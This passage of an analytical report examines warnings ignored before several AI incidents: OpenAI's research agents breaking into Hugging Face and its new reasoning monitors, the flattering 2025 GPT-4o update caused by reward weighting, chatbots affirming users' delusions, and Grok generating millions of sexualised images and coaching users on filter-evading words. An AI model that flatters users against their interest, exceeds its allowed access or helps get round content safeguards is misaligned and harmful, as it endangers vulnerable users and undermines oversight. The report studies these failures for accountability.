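### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first measures were to block ExploitGym completely, cut the research systems' connections to the internet, and, on 25 July, stop all training and use of the research model. OpenAI accepted in its first announcement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that the stricter controls would come "at the cost of research velocity".

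OpenAI's longer-term plan addresses most of the steps at which warning signs had gone no further. To help staff notice problems, the company is extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. The monitoring had concentrated on OpenAI's own use of coding agents. The system notifies both security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. OpenAI also plans to define which behaviours staff must report to someone more senior, and who may pause a test or approve its restart.

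The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June the responders found that the alert was real and still let the test run. A rule like this would have required them to have a reason to continue, whereas in June it seems the default was to let the test run unless somebody had a reason to stop it.

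OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find when it made this claim, so new cases would be a better test. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI already had one in June, two weeks before the attack.

The incident also may not explain every change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

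A later dispute could make staff less willing to pass on warnings. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident, but Korbak says the company told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR.

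The three deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and wrote in a joint letter that the dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, the new alert system covers only what a monitor can detect, so a person still has to be willing to report concerns like the one in the two employees' emails, that the monitoring itself was inadequate.

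## Testers' doubts about the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025

More than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease about a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, against good results from nearly every other check. OpenAI released the new version, which flattered users, and withdrew it within days.

### How a new reward produced flattery

To train a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI first gives it good answers to imitate, then has it write its own answers and rates them. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

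The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's good.)

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 60 and 40 per cent makes the flattering answer win by 0.2 points, although the main signal's scores have not changed.

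OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Staff similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

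Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is risky because the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant, for example, is a poor judge of the reply. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results from having the same person ask and rate.

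OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Others got more worrying replies. ChatGPT praised one user for speaking the truth after they claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls (Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

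The previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an even earlier version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The worst version was public for less than a week, but a milder one remained the default.

### Four kinds of check

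OpenAI ran four kinds of check before releasing an update like this one.

| Check | What OpenAI looked for | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Ability in maths, coding and chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
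| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The gap was surprising because OpenAI's published rules for its models included "don't be sycophantic". Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and free test sets were available online.

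The user trial couldn't make up for the missing test. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, then asked whether users liked it. A more flattering model would do well in both training and the trial, so the good result was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were also more likely to come back daily, but flattery might explain that too.

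OpenAI's managers knew about the testers' doubts and discussed whether to hold the update back because of them. They released it because they trusted what they could measure. A week later, the company said the decision had been "the wrong call".

Lambert has some sympathy for OpenAI. He estimates that it had hundreds of signals to check, most of which looked good, and points out that new models often seem strange in ways that are hard to pin down. We also don't know how often testers had raised similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine.

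OpenAI may also have been in a hurry. Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, according to Georgetown Law. But OpenAI would not have measured sycophancy by spending more time on the same tests.

### What researchers had already published

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, described the danger of models that pursue human approval above all else. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that existing models did something similar. In their automatically generated tests, an imaginary user introduced themselves, mentioning for example their views on politics or philosophy, and then asked a multiple-choice question. According to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models more often repeated the answer the user would prefer.

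These tests were unlike ordinary conversation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, therefore gave more realistic tasks to five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one, they asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, then asked again with a remark from the user added. The assistants commented more warmly on the same text when the user said they liked it or had written it, and more harshly when the user said they disliked it.

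In another task, the researchers replied to the assistant's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the least swayed by such suggestions.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the human ratings that companies use for training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers for which people had picked the better one, and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted people's choices. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers.

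The last experiment compared persuasive answers endorsing 266 common misconceptions with answers correcting them. Claude 2 was trained using a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would choose. This model rated the false answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts.

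Sycophancy has causes other than human ratings. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before the stage of training that uses those ratings, and optimising answers for the same preference model sometimes reduced it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Even the earliest versions deferred to claims in a user's question, but the tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected appeared mostly after later training. However, OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o flattered people more than another, and a change in the reward is a plausible cause of that difference.

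The 2023 paper's match score against the April flattery is about 7 out of 10. It gets 2 points for mechanism, because it showed that rewarding people's preferences can reward agreement, and 2 for consequence, because it found inflated praise for users' own work. It gets 1 point for system because it tested earlier OpenAI models, 1 for setting because the conversations were artificial, and 1 for remedy because it called for training methods that rely less on unaided ratings by non-experts. A strict judge could take one point off mechanism, since those ratings came from paid workers and not from ChatGPT's users, and one off consequence, since much of the paper is about wrong facts. That would leave 5 points, which is still enough for a match.

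The 2022 work scores about 4, just below the cut-off. It described the general tendency and included a test for it, but the test measured agreement with an imaginary user's politics, which only loosely resembles gushing praise.

OpenAI evidently accepted that sycophancy was a problem, because it told its models to avoid it. It also acknowledges that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The published warning seems to have failed at the fourth step, action, because nobody had added a sycophancy test that could delay a release. The flattery therefore counts as foreseen but not acted on, however we interpret the testers' remark.

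### Østergaard's question about delusions

In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots could bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Dolan (2025) in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard argued that a chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine, and that this conflict might feed delusions, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. He imagined one user who thought foreign spies were watching through the chatbot, and another who believed they had worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet.

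There were no verified cases at the time. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard calls the original concern a "gut feeling" that came from trying the chatbots.

By 2025, many reports resembled the imagined cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. A New York accountant came to believe he was living in a simulation, and a Toronto recruiter thought he had discovered a formula that would break the internet.

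By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. But the claim that ChatGPT caused a death is an allegation, which a court would have to decide on evidence about the person's health and circumstances as well as the messages.

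The flattering April update can't explain all of these cases. Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, and that month Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The update also lasted only a few days, while many of the reported conversations went on for weeks. Sycophancy in several versions of GPT-4o is a more plausible contributor than the update alone.

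Whether it did contribute is still uncertain. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard's group screened the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several in whom chatbot use appeared to have worsened delusions or other symptoms. Clinicians have therefore seen the problem, but the records can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) is one of the first clinical reports to include the chatbot conversations, though drugs were also involved in that case.

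Surveys have the same limitation. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, found that young adults at risk of psychosis were much more likely to report delusion-like experiences with chatbots. They make no claim about cause, and people who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on chatbots and psychosis, six of them conceptual.

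According to OpenAI figures reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, and 0.15 per cent express suicidal intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure measures how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT rather than how many it has harmed. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but adds that this opinion is no substitute for testing the hypothesis.

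If they do, the 2023 editorial was a good prediction. It scores 2 each for setting and consequence, because it described vulnerable people developing delusions in conversation with a chatbot. It scores 1 for system, because it discussed ChatGPT before GPT-4o existed. It also scores 1 for mechanism, because Østergaard didn't link the delusions in detail to sycophancy and training on human feedback until 2025, when the flattery was already well known. It scores 0 for remedy, because it urged clinicians to learn about chatbots, which would not have changed the model. The total for the reports of delusions is 6. The editorial's prediction doesn't cover the suicides of people who had no delusions.

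OpenAI may never have seen the article. Dolan reports that it was getting only about 100 views a month as late as May 2025, and a team of engineers might not think to search a psychiatric journal. But OpenAI also had warnings from its own staff. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how an earlier model answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff were then arguing about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends. Some thought it too risky for lonely or distressed people, while others thought adults should be free to use it.

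OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, but that resolved the problem for only one customer and did not address the same danger in OpenAI's later products. Krueger now says some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this after the deaths, so the memos from 2020 would be better evidence than her recollection.

The emails of March 2025 were even more direct. Altman forwarded them to senior colleagues and asked them to investigate, so the warning quickly reached people who could act on it. But OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time, and it released the April update a few weeks later.

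### Was "slightly off" specific enough?

OpenAI and the New York Times give different accounts of what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but some testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model was slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more definite objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team thought the new version felt off. The two report that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

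The difference decides whether the remark was a warning.

| Warning | Failure | Mechanism | System | Setting | Consequence | Remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Flattery | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | Flattery | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Østergaard, 2023 | Delusions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Testers, in OpenAI's account | Flattery | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
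| Testers, in the Times's account | Flattery | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

"Slightly off" could describe a model that was too cold, too wordy or too fond of emojis. The remark is about the right system and implies a delay, but it scores 0 for consequence, so it can't count as a match. An objection to extravagant validation would count, because users complained about that a few days later.

Both accounts could be true. The team may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without writing it into the formal test results, in which case the people making the decision didn't get the most useful detail of the warning. But the employees spoke to reporters months after the failure, so with hindsight they may remember the warning as more specific than it was. The dated Slack messages would probably settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

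Even the testers' vague remark deserved a follow-up. A manager could have asked them for the ten replies that bothered them most, or had someone run a free sycophancy test, such as the one from 2023 that adds "I wrote this" to a request for feedback. That test might have understated the problem if OpenAI had compared the update only with the March version, which was already too flattering. Still, a day or two of checking might have turned the testers' hunch into evidence. The managers instead saw only two options, releasing the update or withholding it on a hunch. The testers' doubts stopped at the third step because the people who received them did not consider them serious enough.

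### Has OpenAI let behaviour block a release?

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' judgments, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". (An A/B test is a trial that gives different versions to different users.)

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports that the company scored models' answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). A model can learn to get better scores without becoming less sycophantic, so the early results from real use are more reassuring. Sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free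 users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones.

OpenAI added tests for mental health and emotional reliance that autumn. It also updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65 to 80 per cent drop in responses that fell short of what the company wanted. Outsiders can't easily check the new tests, and Willison complained that OpenAI had published "vanishingly little detail" about what they contain.

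In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The next month OpenAI released GPT-5.1, even though its everyday version did slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed tests for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports these results and says that OpenAI will investigate further. Early results from real users suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a possible decline on emotional reliance, both with low confidence. The declines were small, and a company that blocked a release whenever one score was slightly worse might never release anything.

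A 2026 release is harder to reconcile with the promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports on long simulated conversations in which users push the model towards harmful replies. In the self-harm test, 9.9 per cent of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3 per cent for the model it replaced. OpenAI accepts that the increase was statistically significant, but it released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies.

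The live trial found no increase in harmful replies, but that is weak evidence against a clear decline in a harder test. The GPT-5.1 card had warned that such trials give very imprecise results, because they are small and harmful replies are rare. OpenAI did have some reasons to launch. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and this time the company looked for harmful replies in the live trial instead of only asking whether users were happy. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate the discrepancy after launch.

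The tests published in the August card don't include one for sycophancy, though OpenAI may still run one internally. OpenAI also released the July versions of GPT-5.6, though their card discloses that they are more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

None of these documents describes a launch that OpenAI blocked because of a model's personality or its treatment of distressed users. The 2026 delay to Astra was over its hacking abilities. OpenAI may have rejected unsuitable versions privately, because it chooses among many candidates for each update. It has kept the part of its promise about measuring behaviour, but the public evidence doesn't show that a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI could provide that evidence by publishing the scores at which it would hold a model back, or an example of a model it held back for such a result.

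## Warnings about Grok's image generator before the scandal of January 2026

In August 2025, fifteen American consumer, privacy and children's groups warned about the image tool made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They wrote that lifting one restriction on the tool "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", meaning realistic fake pictures of people who had not agreed to them. At the turn of the year, xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted millions of sexualised images on X, the social network that xAI owned.

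### The letter of August 2025

xAI released the tool, Grok Imagine, on 4 August 2025. It generated images and could turn them into videos, with a "Spicy" option that allowed nudity. The next day a journalist reported that it had made topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

The coalition's letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), is dated 14 August and describes a test from three days earlier. Users could not apply Spicy mode to real photographs they uploaded, but they could generate a picture that looked like a real person and animate that instead. The groups called the restriction on real photographs "a small moderation choice" that xAI could reverse at any moment, and added that Musk and X had a habit of removing safeguards in the name of free speech.

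The groups asked for an investigation in a letter to the attorneys general of every state, the 93 federal prosecutors' offices and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. They did not address the letter to xAI, though The Verge's *Consumer safety groups are demanding an FTC investigation into Grok's 'Spicy' mode* (2025) covered it the same day.

Some harm had already happened before the August letter, so the letter counts as a warning only about the much larger wave that followed. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that users had complained about Grok undressing women in photographs, and that one such post in June had more than 27 million views. A person who worked on the image generator often saw these requests from the spring onwards and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent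 of them.

### What changed before the scandal

In September 2025, Business Insider published interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of them had seen large amounts of explicit material while training Grok, including requests for images of child sexual abuse, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). In November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on safety, and that staff feared Grok's image generator could spread illegal images.

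xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, two sources told the Post. In December three employees who had worked on safety announced that they were leaving. Gold, in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report, names them as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, Norman Mu and Alex Chen. Gold gives no reason for the departures, so they are evidence that the team had shrunk but not that anyone resigned in protest.

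Late that month xAI built its image editor into X. A user could now reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. X's filters typically found child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, which a newly edited picture would not match. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the editor rose sharply.

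### Counting the images

In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before. Both counts cover every image Grok posted, including harmless ones.

To estimate how many of the posts were sexualised, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images of women and the other classified images as sexual or not. People checked a selection of the results. At least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

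The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate of the total as 3,002,712. This estimate is higher than the Times's figure mainly because the Center included men and children, and possibly because its definition, which covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, was broader.

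The sample was large enough that chance could move the Center's total by only about 30,000 images either way. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds further error.

Neither organisation could establish who had consented. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found that the trend may have begun with adult performers who asked Grok for pictures of themselves to use as advertising. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* calls all 3 million images non-consensual, but the Center's method can't establish that. But both counts leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. They also count images rather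 than victims, and one woman may appear in many images.

### How well the letter matched

The letter concerned a somewhat different product from the one in the scandal. *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026), a second letter from the Consumer Federation of America, acknowledges that in August the feature was part of a standalone app that made it somewhat difficult to use real photographs. By January, Grok was editing real photographs inside the social network X. According to company filings that Oregon later cited, X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users.

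| Aspect | Lowest fair score | Best estimate | Highest fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| System | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consequence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Implied remedy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The groups get 2 points for mechanism because they blamed the removal of limits on real photographs. A strict judge could give them 1, since they were writing about a video option and didn't foresee that strangers would summon Grok in replies. They get only 1 point for setting for the same reason.

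The phrase "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" describes the consequence well. In their letter, the groups mention the danger to under-age users but don't predict sexualised images of children, so a judge who treats those as the core of the failure would give a score of 1. The groups formally asked only for investigations, but they implied that the restriction should be kept. The main limit X adopted in January was similar to that restriction.

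This total may be slightly generous, because the prediction takes up only one sentence of the letter, among complaints about age checks, training data and publicity rights. The groups also thought Grok might reproduce real faces because xAI had trained it on people's photographs, whereas in January users gave it the photographs they wanted changed. Even the lowest fair score is still high enough for a match. The failure counts as foreseen but not acted on, because no adequate change was made before the harm occurred.

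### What xAI's leaders knew

Musk was publicly enthusiastic about explicit content, and in August he posted that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed. The Post obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept working with sexual material. But the company's rules banned pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualisation of children, so it clearly recognised the general danger.

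At least one person at xAI knew about the problem by 1 January, when an employee publicly thanked a user who had complained about pictures of children in bikinis and wrote that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. Two days later Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The first limit on Grok's image generation came on 8 January.

The claim that leaders received specific warnings before the scandal is harder to establish because it rests on unnamed sources. Two people told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that users could make sexual images of children or celebrities. A source told CNN that staff had raised concerns with Musk himself, though these were about inappropriate content in general. Another said that at a meeting a few weeks before the scandal, Musk was "really unhappy"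 about restrictions on Grok Imagine.

These accounts agree, but the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, and both published after the outcome was known. The Information's November report is especially useful because its sources, though also unnamed, could not have been influenced by the scandal. The messages that the safety teams reportedly sent would be the best evidence, and the lawsuits may make them public.

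Grok posted an "apology" for an image of two young girls. Many people took it for an admission, but it is not evidence. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) points out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it and that xAI itself had said nothing.

### The company's account

In January 2026 Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts gets around that, xAI fixes the bug immediately. He said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. This denial didn't address images of children in minimal clothing or sexual poses, which were the subject of most of the public concern.

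SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reproduces a fuller account that SpaceX's AI division gave in November. The division blames people who deliberately broke the rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company says it acted promptly to tighten its protections and now screens every prompt before an image is made and every image afterwards. It has also sued at least two people for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images.

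This is a poor explanation for the January images as a whole, though it may well be accurate about the most explicit ones. Users mostly just tagged Grok and asked for a bikini, and if getting such pictures had taken much effort, Grok would hardly have posted well over a million of them in nine days. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that companies can build safeguards that check an image for children and make the model more cautious. These would slow Grok down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, and a company trying to gain users might be reluctant to accept those drawbacks.

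### Two limits and what got past them

On 8 January X restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, though Virginia later alleged that the change let the company profit from images it had failed to stop. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also didn't cover private use of Grok's app and website. xAI had promised to block such images in the app only where they were illegal, and the Post found that American users could still make them in the app. In February Reuters reporters got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people in them had not consented,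 according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). Investigators in Virginia found the moderation inconsistent and said Grok advised users which words to avoid.

The January changes therefore reduced the harm on X but did not end it elsewhere. That month, thirty-five state attorneys general accepted that the volume appeared to have fallen, as the Washington State Attorney General announced, but demanded assurances that the safeguards would last.

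### Investigations, lawsuits and a ban

After the images became public, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California announced one into xAI two days later. On 26 January the EU began examining whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). That inquiry is the most relevant to whether the company foresaw the harm, because the Commission could require X to produce its risk assessment.

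In February, Ofcom excluded xAI from its investigation because British law restricts what the regulator can do about images made by standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains. Ofcom narrowed the case against X in October, when the investigation was still open, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Baltimore sued xAI in March 2026, and more than a dozen individuals have also sued. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to do so. They allege that Musk's AI companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The allegations are unresolved (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

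Oregon's evidence includes the number of reports of suspected child exploitation that X and xAI sent to the US national clearinghouse, which rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The figures cover suspected exploitation of every kind, so we can't tell from them how many of the extra reports concerned Grok's images.

An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December 2026. The text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits selling or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

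*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. If the ban had applied a year earlier, xAI would have had to consider the problem before adding the editor to X. But many of the January images showed women in bikinis, and it isn't obvious that a bikini picture shows "intimate parts", so the ban might not have covered a large share of the images the Center counted.

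### Where the warnings stopped

At the company, the August letter failed at the second step as far as the public record shows, because there is no proof that anyone who controlled Grok read it. That reading is generous to the company, given the press coverage. If managers did read the letter, it failed at acceptance or action, as did the staff warnings if the unnamed sources are right. Internal warnings also had trouble at the second step, according to two people who told the Post that X's safety teams struggled to find out which xAI team to contact.

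The authorities received the letter. When Winters wrote to them again on 5 January, he mentioned no investigation resulting from the first request and asked, "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?" Some offices may have investigated privately, while others may have thought the matter minor or lacked the staff. Without their records, the safest label is again "stopped at acceptance or action".

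The authorities' inaction is easier to defend than xAI's. In August the restriction on real photographs was still in place, and prosecutors normally act on what a company has done rather than what it might do. The federal requirement that platforms remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint did not take effect until May 2026. But the Taylor Swift videos already existed, and by the coalition's count 38 states had laws against such images. An attorney general could at least have asked xAI to keep the restriction, or to test any change before releasing it. Virginia and Oregon, whose attorneys general had received the letter, sued fifteen months later.

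## What official inquiries found about Uber, Tesla and Robodebt

Much of what the public knows about the warnings at OpenAI and xAI comes from leaks or from the companies themselves. In three other cases, official investigators had far better access because they could compel evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash of an Uber test car and a series of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, and a royal commission investigated an Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt. As a result, we know in some detail who could have acted on each warning and what they did instead, although the email in the Uber case reached the public through a leak.

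### Uber: an email five days before a death

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. He blamed the technology and the operators, the employees who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. One car had driven along a pavement for several metres. Another avoided a collision only because the vehicle beside it swerved. Managers had left records of such incidents unread for days or even weeks.

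Miller proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85 per cent, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. He also wanted Uber to return to two operators per car, as The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) reports.

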